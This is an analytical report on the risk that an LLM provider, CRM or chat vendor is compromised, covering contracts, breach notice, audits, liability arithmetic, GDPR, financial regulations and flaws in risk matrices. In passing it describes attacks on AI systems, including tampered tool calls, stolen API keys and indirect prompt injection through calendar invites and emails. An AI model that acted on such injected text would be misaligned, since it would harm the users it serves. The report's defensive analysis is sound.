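Limits on data use help mostly before a breach. A provider that may not train on the retailer's conversations has less reason to keep copies, so there is less to steal. After a breach, the limits help the retailer argue that the provider held data it should have deleted, but they don't recover the data. Prompts can also be stolen despite a zero data retention flag, as some were in Moore's study.

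A retailer notified of a new subprocessor can ask what data that company will hold, but only if someone reads the notice. Salesforce customers must fill in a form to get these notices. Anthropic treats customers who don't object within 15 days as having consented. Salesforce's June 2026 subprocessor list includes companies that run generative AI models, according to ConductAtlas. A retailer that switched on AI features in its CRM might therefore send customer data to an LLM provider it never chose.

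Objecting to a new subprocessor gives the retailer little power. Salesforce has up to 60 days to offer a way to avoid using the subprocessor. If Salesforce can't, the retailer may cancel the affected service and get its prepaid fees back. OpenAI offers a similar right to cancel, and Anthropic promises to look for a solution in good faith.

All three vendors accept responsibility for a breach at a subprocessor much as if they had done the work themselves. The retailer therefore doesn't have to pursue a cloud company it has no contract with, but the vendor's liability cap still applies.

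How quickly the retailer can leave a vendor depends on its contract. Anthropic's customers can end the agreement at any time. Salesforce sells fixed-term subscriptions, and a customer can leave early for cause only if Salesforce commits a material breach and fails to fix it within 30 days. If attackers stole the retailer's contacts using a token taken from a chat product, the retailer would struggle to show that Salesforce had committed such a breach, so it would probably have to keep paying until the term ended. Before signing, it should check that it can load an exported copy of its records into another CRM, because 30 days would leave little time to discover a problem.

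### Breach notice and help during an incident

Before a breach, a notice clause mainly gives the vendor a reason to keep an up-to-date list of whom to call. After a breach, it sets a deadline for giving notice, which starts only when the vendor becomes aware of the breach. The three providers in Moore's study didn't know about the thefts until he told them, so even a one-hour deadline would not have started until then.

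Of the three, only Anthropic promises a limit in hours, but it also defines a breach most narrowly. Its definition covers a breach of "Anthropic's security", while those of OpenAI and Salesforce expressly include their subprocessors. If an intruder took the retailer's prompts from a cloud company that Anthropic uses, Anthropic could argue that the 48-hour limit didn't apply, although it must hold its subprocessors to similar terms.

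All three definitions require some loss, alteration or exposure of customer data, so a vendor that finds an intruder but no sign of stolen data may not have to tell its customers yet. Context.ai learned of its stolen tokens only the month after it found the intruder. The definitions also fit tampering poorly. If an attacker changed a $45 refund to $200, the altered tool call would come from the provider and wouldn't be data that the retailer submitted. But an attacker who could change the response could almost certainly read the request too, and that exposure would meet the definitions.

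OpenAI asks more of its own suppliers than it offers its customers. In its supplier addendum, OpenAI (2023) requires:

- notice within 48 hours of any compromise of the systems that handle its data, even if nobody has found a theft
- continuing updates, including the identity of every person affected
- a written report on the cause, with a plan for repairs
- help with audits at no additional cost to OpenAI

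The retailer could use this list when it negotiates with smaller vendors. It is also good evidence that a large technology company considers such terms reasonable.

Even these terms leave room for delay. Windows Central's *OpenAI confirms major data breach exposing users names email addresses and more* quotes OpenAI as saying that Mixpanel first reported only that it was investigating, and shared the affected dataset later. Such a bare warning can meet a 48-hour deadline, but the retailer can't notify the affected customers until it knows who they are.

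Early notices can also be wrong. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Salesloft at first said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But the attacker had also used Drift's tokens to read email. A useful clause therefore requires corrections as well as a first notice.

A company may need help from a vendor that wasn't the source of the breach. After the Drift thefts, McDermott Will & Schulte advised clients to ask their vendors whether any secrets the clients had sent them were in an application connected to Drift. A general duty to cooperate would oblige a vendor to answer, but a clause that covers only the vendor's own breaches might not.

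### Audit rights and SOC 2 reports

Few retailers will inspect an LLM provider. An audit takes staff and money, and the customer and vendor must agree on its scope in advance. Salesforce asks for three weeks' notice and charges for its time. It allows an on-site audit if its reports lack the information the customer needs, if the law requires one, or after it has told the customer of a breach. The audit can cover only sites that Salesforce or its affiliates run, so a customer worried about Drift could not have used such an audit to inspect Salesloft.

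The right to audit a vendor is more useful after a breach, when the customer has specific questions. Anthropic normally charges the customer for its own costs during an audit, but not if the audit responds to a security breach. OpenAI makes the customer pay in every case and, where the law permits, may offer a summary of its audit reports instead of an audit.

Most customers rely on a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes it under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes a system and the controls that protect it, such as removing accounts when employees leave, and the accountants give their opinion of those controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

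Accountants usually test samples. If 300 people left a company during the year, the accountants might check 25 of their accounts and find that staff had closed all 25 on time. This is decent evidence that the routine works, but staff could still have forgotten a few of the other accounts, and an attacker may need only one.

A SOC 2 report doesn't establish that nobody has broken in, that the software has no flaws or that a model's responses reach the customer unaltered. It also covers only the systems in the vendor's description. The October 24 intrusion at Fireworks came through research machines at an outside cloud company, and a report on the live service could easily leave those machines out. Vendors can also exclude their suppliers' controls, in which case the report lists controls that those suppliers and the customer are supposed to operate.

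The retailer should therefore read not only the opinion at the front but also the description, which shows whether the report covers training data and stored keys, and the test results, which list the controls that failed. Salesforce will also share audit reports on its subprocessors where it can, and Anthropic will provide a summary of its latest penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in.

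### The liability arithmetic

Suppose the retailer exported all 200,000 contacts to its LLM provider for training, and an intruder copied the folder. If the investigation, letters, extra support and lost sales cost $10 per customer, the total would be $2 million. The retailer could recover at most

min(*C*, *D*)

where *C* is the liability cap and *D* is the part of the loss that the contract allows it to claim. With a cap of 12 months' fees, *C* is $60,000, or 3% of the loss. The retailer would bear the other $1.94 million, and it would first have to show that the provider broke the contract.

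| Situation | Most the retailer could recover | Share of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| LLM provider breached, after a full year as a customer | $60,000 | 3% |
| LLM provider breached, after three months as a customer | $15,000 | 0.75% |
| LLM provider breached, with a negotiated cap of five years' fees | $300,000 | 15% |
| Chat product breached, at $6,000 a year with a similar cap | $6,000 | 0.3% |
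| Claim against the CRM company after a theft with the chat product's token | Probably nothing | 0% |

Because a vendor's liability cap depends on the price of its product and the loss depends on the data it can reach, the worst case for the retailer is a cheap chat product with access to every contact. Even without a cap, the product's maker may be too small to pay a large claim.

The last row follows from Salesforce's disclaimer of responsibility for disclosure of customer data that results from access by an outside application or its provider. A customer might argue that a thief with a stolen token is neither of these, but it would have to win that argument before it could hold Salesforce responsible. Salesforce's *Data Processing Addendum* (2023) already excluded outside applications before the Drift attack, so the exclusion isn't a reaction to it.

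Anthropic and Salesforce also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI lifts that exclusion if it breaks its security promises, but the cap still applies. The exclusion hardly matters under a $60,000 cap, because the letters and the investigation alone would cost more. But if the retailer negotiated a $1 million cap and $1.3 million of its loss was lost sales, the exclusion would limit its recovery to $700,000.

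Gross negligence, which means something much worse than an ordinary mistake, removes OpenAI's liability cap. Lawyers would argue over whether failing to revoke an exposed key for months qualifies.

### Who indemnifies whom

The three vendors' indemnities cover claims that the service infringes intellectual property, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend this protection to the model's output. None of the vendors offers an indemnity for a data breach, so the retailer would have to defend itself if shoppers sued it over stolen conversations.

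The customer's own indemnity is broader. All three agreements require the customer to cover certain third-party claims involving data it supplied. Anthropic and Salesforce make an exception where their own breach of the agreement led to the claim. OpenAI's clause states no such exception, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caps what the customer might owe under this indemnity. A court might well refuse to make a retailer pay for a provider's security failure, but the retailer should ask for a written exception.

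Anthropic and OpenAI also hold customers responsible for activity under their accounts, including stolen usage, and the liability caps don't limit the fees a customer owes. If a thief used the retailer's key to run up $100,000 in a day, the retailer would owe the whole amount under the standard terms. If the provider had leaked the key, the retailer could claim the money back, but probably only up to $60,000, so a spending limit would protect it better than the contract terms do.

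### What GDPR adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies established in the EU, and to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. The retailer would have to comply if it sold kettles to customers in France. It would be the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and its LLM provider and CRM company would be processors, which handle the data on its behalf.

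Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between controller and processor. Compound's *Anthropic Data Processing Addendum GDPR Article 28 compliance review guide* lists the required terms, including help with breach notification, deletion or return of data when the service ends, and support for audits. This is largely why the three vendors' addenda look so similar. The article also requires controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, so the retailer can't defend a careless choice of vendor by pointing to a signed contract.

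Article 33 requires a processor to tell the controller of a breach without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours, where feasible, to tell its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. European regulators generally start the 72 hours when the processor tells the controller. Even if Anthropic takes its full 48 hours to tell the controller, the authority should therefore hear within five days of Anthropic discovering the breach. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a 96-hour deadline that would apply only to high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version is in force.

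A liability cap between the retailer and its provider doesn't bind anyone else. Under GDPR, people harmed by a violation can claim compensation from a controller or processor responsible for it. Violations of Article 28 or 33 can also bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A retailer that sells only in the United States would mainly face state laws. Every state requires companies to notify people of certain breaches, and a vendor that holds data for another company generally has to tell that company when the data is breached.

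### Rules and guidance for financial firms

| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), applied since January 2025 | Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies in the EU, plus technology suppliers that regulators designate as critical | Binding |
| New York's guidance on third-party providers, October 2025 | Companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services | Explains existing binding rules |
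| US bank regulators' guidance on third parties, June 2023 | Banks supervised by the Federal Reserve, the FDIC or the OCC | Not binding in itself, but examiners refer to it |
| FINRA's alert on Drift, 2025 | US brokerage firms that belong to FINRA | A warning, with no new rules |

DORA regulates contracts most closely. A financial firm must keep a register of its technology suppliers and include certain terms in their contracts, such as a duty to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm also needs an exit plan and extensive rights to inspect the supplier. The three vendors' published terms probably don't meet these requirements because they restrict when audits can happen and what they can cover, so a bank would need a special addendum.

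New York's guidance covers vendor relationships from selection to termination. It adds no new requirements, but the state's cybersecurity regulation already requires licensed firms to have a policy for third-party providers and to report certain incidents, including those at a provider, within 72 hours.

The federal guidance for banks takes a similar approach. A separate, binding federal rule requires a bank to tell its regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours. Its service providers must warn the bank if an incident disrupts their services for four hours or more. The rule suits outages better than theft, because an intruder can quietly copy prompts without disrupting services.

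According to BTW Media, FINRA's alert warned that attackers could use the stolen tokens to impersonate Drift and enter customers' systems. Brokerage firms then had to find out whether Drift could reach their Salesforce records and whether those records contained secrets.

None of these four documents binds the retailer, but the retailer may still benefit from them. A vendor that sells to banks has probably already written a stronger addendum, and the retailer can ask for the same one.

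### Lawsuits after the CRM thefts

In September 2025, people whose personal details were stolen from companies' Salesforce accounts began filing proposed class actions against Salesforce in federal court in California. They never signed Salesforce's agreement, so its liability cap doesn't apply to them, but they also can't sue for breach of it as easily as a customer could. They have to show that Salesforce owed them a duty of care and breached it, even though the thieves got in by using valid tokens or tricking the customers' employees.

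Plaintiffs also have to show harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone isn't enough to claim damages in federal court. A shopper who lost money to a fake refund email has a much stronger case than one who only had an address in the same stolen file.

Disputes between customers and LLM providers may never produce a public ruling, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require arbitration, which is usually private. A lack of reported cases against LLM providers would therefore be weak evidence that their customers were satisfied. Disputes under Salesforce's agreement go to ordinary courts.

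### Do contracts only shift blame?

The liability terms support the view that contracts only shift blame. They leave the retailer with at least 97% of the example loss, and they make a break-in less likely only by giving the vendor a small financial reason to be careful.

Notice and audit rights are usually proposed as ways to shorten a breach. A notice deadline shortens only the time between the vendor noticing the breach and telling the customer, not the time the vendor takes to notice or the customer takes to act. The published cases suggest that this seldom prevents the theft. The intruder opened Uber's storage a day after Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials, well within a 48-hour deadline, and Cloudflare lost its support cases before anyone revoked Drift's tokens.

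Faster notice limits what thieves can do after a breach. BTW Media points out that a few days can determine whether customers replace their secrets before someone uses them. A 48-hour deadline counted from the revocation of Drift's tokens would have given Cloudflare one more day to replace its own tokens. An extra day helps, but it isn't a reliable defence because thieves can try stolen keys within hours.

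Audit rights might help a vendor find an intruder sooner, but no published account of these breaches attributes the discovery to a customer's audit. Customers would probably achieve more by asking a few specific questions before signing. For example, a Gainsight customer could have asked how old the oldest working token was.

The retailer has little chance of changing a large LLM provider's terms, but it may have more influence over the company that makes its chat product. It would be most useful to ask for notice within 24 hours of any suspected token theft, sent to an address that staff check at weekends. The retailer could then revoke the token itself without waiting for the investigation. A small vendor may well agree, since this costs it much less than a higher liability cap.

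## Why is vendor compromise often rated low priority, and is that right?

Published assessments seldom give vendor compromise a low score. The evidence that it is a low priority comes mostly from companies' behavior, since few of them review their suppliers' security. The example retailer can't prevent a break-in at the LLM provider, so it is reasonable to put little effort into trying, but it would be a mistake to put as little into limiting the damage.

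### Published ratings

In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) tested ThreatFinderAI, a tool that suggests threats based on a diagram of a system. They tried it on a system much like the retailer's, at a legal advice company that kept its customer records in a cloud CRM and wanted a hosted language model to draft objection letters. The company's main concern was keeping customer data confidential. It worried less about altered letters, because an adviser would check each one, and less about outages, because staff could still write letters by hand.

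After filtering, three threats to the customer data remained: leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the model's output, and theft from the CRM. The team set CRM theft aside as "already known" and gave it no score, rather than a low one, because the records were already in the cloud and the study was about the risk of adding a language model.

This is a sensible way to decide whether to add a model, but it overlooks the older risk if nobody has assessed it. Connecting an agent also changes that risk, because the agent needs its own CRM token and may act on altered records.

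For the other two threats, the company estimated its losses in Swiss francs. It expected up to five incidents in ten years that would drive customers away, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 francs. A simulation gave a middle estimate of about 1.8 million francs. The paper describes its results as annualized, but this one makes sense only as a ten-year total, since five incidents at the highest cost would total only 2.5 million over the decade. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could check such estimates, because there was too little data on AI risks.

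Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, scored 50 attacks on language models used in education. Their method, DREAD, gives each attack up to 10 points for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then takes the average. Supply chain attacks scored

(10 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 5) / 5 = 7.0

which counts as high. None of the 50 attacks came out as low, but 27 scored higher than supply chain attacks. Only seven other attacks also got full marks for both damage and affected users. Supply chain attacks lost points because the researchers considered them difficult to repeat and carry out, and thought an attacker would need expert knowledge to find a weakness.

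The breaches of 2025 and 2026 suggest that some of those scores are too low. On the DREAD scale used here, an attack scores 10 for exploitability if the attacker needs only available tools or public information. The thief who found Together AI's key in a public code repository met that criterion. Raising that one score to 10 brings the average to 8.0. Zahid and colleagues say that the scores are subjective and that other experts would probably choose different ones.

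*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) scores 52 threats using two common methods. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a score out of 10. The OWASP Risk Rating gives a label based on likelihood and technical impact, and the paper also multiplies those two values to get a number out of 81. The table shows the threats closest to vendor compromise and LLMjacking.

| Threat | CVSS | OWASP Risk Rating |
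|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a model's software dependencies | 7.5, high | 48.9, critical |
| Stealing API keys | 5.8, medium | 44.5, critical |
| Running up the victim's usage bill | 6.9, medium | 40.5, critical |
| Fake plugins | 5.3, medium | 32.2, high |
| Exploiting the system's other dependencies | 5.8, medium | 19.9, high |

Under the OWASP method, only two of the 52 threats scored higher than an attack on a model's dependencies. But the scores don't show how often attacks happen, because Moia and colleagues assumed in each case that the target had a weakness the attacker could exploit. They also left out business impact, such as lost customers. Their list has no separate entry for a break-in at a hosted LLM provider, so a company could check all 52 threats and still miss it.

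### Why attacks by outsiders score higher

Attacks that any outsider can try tend to get higher ratings. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, rated 14 indirect prompt injection attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, delivered through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The researchers averaged six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, to estimate likelihood. For most of the attacks, the factors were:

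- equipment: an ordinary laptop (3)
- expertise: about that of a computing graduate (2)
- opportunity: any time (3)
- knowledge: the victim's email address (2)
- preparation: less than a day (3)
- action by the victim: something routine, such as asking about the day's meetings (2)

The average is 2.5, which counts as "very likely". The researchers then combined likelihood with impact in a matrix and rated 10 of the 14 attacks high, very high or critical. That is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

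The same method would give a vendor break-in a lower likelihood, but not necessarily a low risk. Suppose an attacker needs a laptop (3), a graduate's skills (2), an opportunity that comes up about once a month (1), a stolen password (1) and months of preparation (0), but no action by the victim (3). The average is 1.67, or "moderately likely". In the method's matrix, that likelihood combined with a critical impact gives a high risk. A critical impact gets a low risk rating only if the average likelihood is below 0.6. The method is designed for individuals, so it counts a loss of over $10,000 as critical, and a company would need to set its own bands.

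### What companies do about their suppliers

Surveys give better evidence than the published scores do that vendor compromise is treated as a low priority. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a UK government study, found that 15% of businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers and 6% look at their wider supply chain. Among large businesses, 48% review their immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of the smallest.

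Only 30% of businesses had carried out any cyber risk assessment, so many of the others have probably never rated vendor compromise at all, rather than rating it too low.

Annual reports show a similar pattern among listed companies, though it is changing quickly. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 UK companies. In 2025, 12.2% of reports mentioned an AI risk involving third parties or the supply chain, up from 0.3% in 2020. That risk ranked sixth of ten categories, well behind cybersecurity at 25.7%. In the 339 reports for 2026 collected by April, the share had risen to 32.2%.

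Some of that rise comes from companies writing more about AI risk in general. But among reports that mentioned any AI risk, the share that mentioned third-party risk also grew, from about 30% in 2025 to almost half in early 2026.

These counts are rough because the model's risk categories often differed from a human reader's, and early 2026 reports may not be typical of the year. A company can also manage its vendors well without telling its shareholders. Still, only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained AI risk disclosure that Jaworski and Sutton considered substantive, meaning it described a specific mechanism and concrete measures. Most companies that mentioned a risk said little about what they were doing to address it.

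### Do the reasons for a low priority hold up?

Nassi and colleagues say the industry often underestimates attacks on AI systems because few have happened outside laboratories and because people assume they require rare expertise. People could give the same two reasons for rating vendor compromise low priority.

The claim that there are few known cases was more convincing before August 2025. Since then, attackers have stolen CRM records through several connected vendors and customer data from several LLM providers. More broadly, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in its latest annual study, which uses 2025 data. The share was 30% in the previous edition, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026).

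Verizon's figure covers more than vendor compromise. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) explains that the previous edition's count included flaws in vendors' software, so an attack on an unpatched product in a company's own office could qualify. The figure is also a share of breaches, not the chance that a particular company will have one. If a company had a 10% chance of a breach in a given year, a 48% share would imply about a 5% chance of one involving a third party.

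The lack of known cases in which attackers altered responses at a breached LLM provider is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose 100 providers each went a year with no known case, and customers would have noticed any such attack. A yearly risk of 3% per provider would still be just about plausible, because the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If customers noticed only half of such attacks, a risk of about 6% would be equally plausible.

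The effort an attack requires is a better reason for a low rating, especially for attacks that alter live responses. But an assessment should compare that effort with everything the attacker can gain. If breaking into a vendor with 500 customers took 1,000 hours, the effort would come to two hours per customer. An attacker who would never spend 1,000 hours on one online retailer might well spend them to reach 500 companies. Many of the known intruders also saved time by using leaked or stolen credentials.

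Companies also trust large vendors, with some justification. But trusting a famous provider is no reason to trust the small company that makes the website chat product. Research on detecting altered responses also usually assumes that the provider is honest, so an assessment based on it may unintentionally leave out compromised providers.

Another reason is that the customer has no patch to apply. Security teams often organize their work around flaws they can fix, so a weakness on a vendor's server never appears on their list. Customers can still protect themselves without a patch. Okta couldn't fix Drift, but Okta's IP address allow-list stopped the thief from using Drift's token.

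The belief that contracts transfer the risk is the weakest of these reasons. The LLM provider's liability is capped at $60,000, so with a 3% yearly chance of a $2 million loss, the contract would reduce the retailer's average yearly loss only from $60,000 to $58,200. Insurance can transfer far more, and 47% of UK businesses have some cover for cyber risks. The retailer would need to check that its policy covers a break-in at a supplier and has a high enough limit.

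More visible threats also draw attention away from vendor compromise. In the UK survey, 38% of businesses had experienced phishing in the past year, and 69% of the businesses and charities that had any breach or attack named phishing as the most disruptive kind. Employees see phishing emails every week, but they can't see someone copying records from a vendor's server. The survey includes only attacks that businesses noticed and were willing to report, so it probably undercounts vendor thefts more than phishing.

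The typical cost of an attack can also be misleading. The businesses surveyed put the median cost of their most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and the most expensive 5% of cases started at £4,000. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) reports an average of $6 million in IBM's latest study. The UK figures include phishing emails that did no harm, while IBM's covers data breaches. A few huge losses can also raise an average. A manager who judges the risk by the typical attack will expect to lose almost nothing, even though a serious vendor breach could cost millions.

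### How a risk matrix can hide the problem

Many companies rank their risks with a five-by-five matrix. They score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The retailer might use these bands:

| Score | Chance per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $10,000 to $50,000 |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | $50,000 to $250,000 |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $250,000 to $1 million |
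| 5 | Over 50% | Over $1 million |

Suppose the retailer has a 3% yearly chance of losing $2 million through a vendor breach and a 60% chance of losing $100,000 to phishing. These figures are invented. The expected loss, or average yearly cost, is the chance multiplied by the loss:

- Vendor breach: 0.03 × $2,000,000 = $60,000
- Phishing: 0.60 × $100,000 = $60,000

The averages are equal, but the vendor breach scores 2 × 5 = 10 and phishing scores 5 × 3 = 15. A manager who works down from the highest score will deal with phishing first and may never reach the vendor breach.

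*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) showed mathematically why such problems occur. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%, and it can give the same rating to very different risks. In the retailer's matrix, a 2% chance of losing $1.5 million and a 4% chance of losing $20 million both score 10, although their expected losses are $30,000 and $800,000.

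A matrix can even rank risks in the wrong order. A 55% chance of losing $60,000 scores 15, but its expected loss is only $33,000, far below that of the $20 million risk. Cox found that when the more frequent risks are also the less severe ones, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Phishing is common and usually causes small losses, while a major vendor breach is rare and expensive, so a company should be especially careful when using a matrix to compare them.

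The scores from Moia and colleagues contain a similar reversal. An attack that disables some of a model's capabilities scored 33.1 and was rated "medium", while one that steals user data scored 24.4 and was rated "high". The score is the product of likelihood and impact, but the OWASP method sorts each into bands before combining them into a rating, so an attack with a higher score can get a lower rating.

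Julian Talbot (2018) says that risk matrices encourage discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and help keep a workshop on track. He also warns that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with actual quantities and probability distributions.

Using quantities still requires guesswork. Nobody can say whether the retailer's chance of a vendor breach is 3% or 6%, and the higher figure would double the expected loss. It would also raise the matrix score from 10 to 15, so the matrix depends on the same guess but makes it harder to see. Reporting a range is more honest. A chance of 1% to 6% gives an expected loss of $20,000 to $120,000 a year.

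Risks with equal expected losses can also affect a business very differently. Over ten years, the retailer should expect about six phishing losses of $100,000 each, which it can plan for. It has a 26% chance of at least one $2 million vendor breach, which might put it out of business. About 74% of retailers in this position would have no vendor breach in that time, and they might conclude that their vendors were safe.

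### Several vendors and shared suppliers

A company that rates each vendor separately may conclude that every one of them is a minor risk. Suppose the retailer has eight vendors, each with a 3% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.03)⁸ = 1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22%

The chance that at least one of the retailer's eight vendors is breached is about 22% in a year and about 70% over five years. The 22% is not the chance of losing $2 million, since some vendors may hold little data. But if a risk register lists each vendor separately and marks each one "unlikely", readers can miss that a breach at one of them is fairly likely.

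Vendors aren't fully independent of one another, because they often share suppliers. Several may use the same cloud company, login service or open-source library. Jaworski and Sutton found that 2025 annual reports naming an AI vendor often named the same few, led by Microsoft in 98 reports and Google in 47.

Suppose all eight of the retailer's vendors use the same cloud company, which has a 2% yearly chance of a breach that exposes them all. Each vendor also has about a 1% chance of a breach of its own, so its total risk is still 3%. The chance of at least one breach is now

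1 − 0.98 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 10%

This is less than half the earlier figure, because the breaches tend to happen together. But the chance that all eight vendors are breached in the same year rises from less than one in a trillion to at least 2%. The retailer would then have to revoke eight sets of credentials, search eight sets of logs and perhaps manage without several products at once, and its standby LLM provider might be one of the breached vendors.

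The calculation that assumes independence therefore overstates how often the retailer will have a bad year and understates how bad it could be. The retailer would need to ask each vendor where it hosts customer data and stores its keys to find out which situation it is in. Only 6% of UK businesses look beyond their immediate suppliers, so few are likely to know which situation applies to them.

A breach can also spread from one vendor to another, as it did from Context.ai to Vercel. If the 3% estimates don't include this risk, they are too low.

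### The best case for a low priority

The best defence of a low rating is that a company should give priority to risks it can reduce, even over larger ones it can't. The retailer can't inspect its LLM provider's servers or replace the provider's security staff, and time its employees spend worrying about them leaves less for problems inside the company. Only 47% of UK businesses require two-factor authentication, and a business that doesn't should probably fix that before studying its vendors' suppliers.

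This argument is right about how to spend time and money, but it justifies a low priority only for the part of the risk that the retailer can't change. Once it has chosen a vendor, the retailer has little influence over the chance of a break-in, but much more over how much it would lose in one.

Suppose the retailer could spend $15,000 a year on deleting old exports and restricting what each connected product can read. A theft would then expose 50,000 customers instead of 200,000. At $10 per customer, the loss would fall from $2 million to $500,000, and the average yearly saving would be

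0.03 × ($2,000,000 − $500,000) = $45,000

This is three times the cost of the control. The control would break even at a 1% chance of a breach, since 1% of $1.5 million is $15,000. The retailer therefore only needs to be reasonably confident that the true chance is above 1%, without knowing whether it is 3% or 6%.

The matrix makes this control look less useful than it is. The vendor breach's total score would drop only from 10 to 8, because its impact score would fall from 5 to 4 and its likelihood score would stay at 2. If the retailer instead spent the $15,000 on phishing defenses and halved the chance of a loss from 60% to 30%, the phishing score would drop further, from 15 to 12, but the average saving would be only $30,000. Cox warned that companies can't allocate money effectively based on a matrix's categories, because the categories don't show how much each measure would save.

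A low priority can still be correct for a smaller business. A shop with 2,000 customers would lose about $20,000 at the same cost per customer. With a 3% yearly chance of a compromise, even a perfect control would save it only $600 a year on average, so it shouldn't spend $15,000 on one. It could still disconnect products it no longer uses, which costs almost nothing.

The answer also depends on the type of attack. An intruder at the LLM provider who inflated fifty refunds might cost the retailer $7,750. If the chance of this is 3% a year, the expected loss is about $230 a year, so the retailer is right to rank this fraud low once its own software enforces the refund limit. Stolen contact records could cost it far more. A company whose agent can approve $50,000 supplier payments would be wrong to copy the retailer's rating, because a single altered tool call could cost it more than six times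 as much as all fifty refunds.
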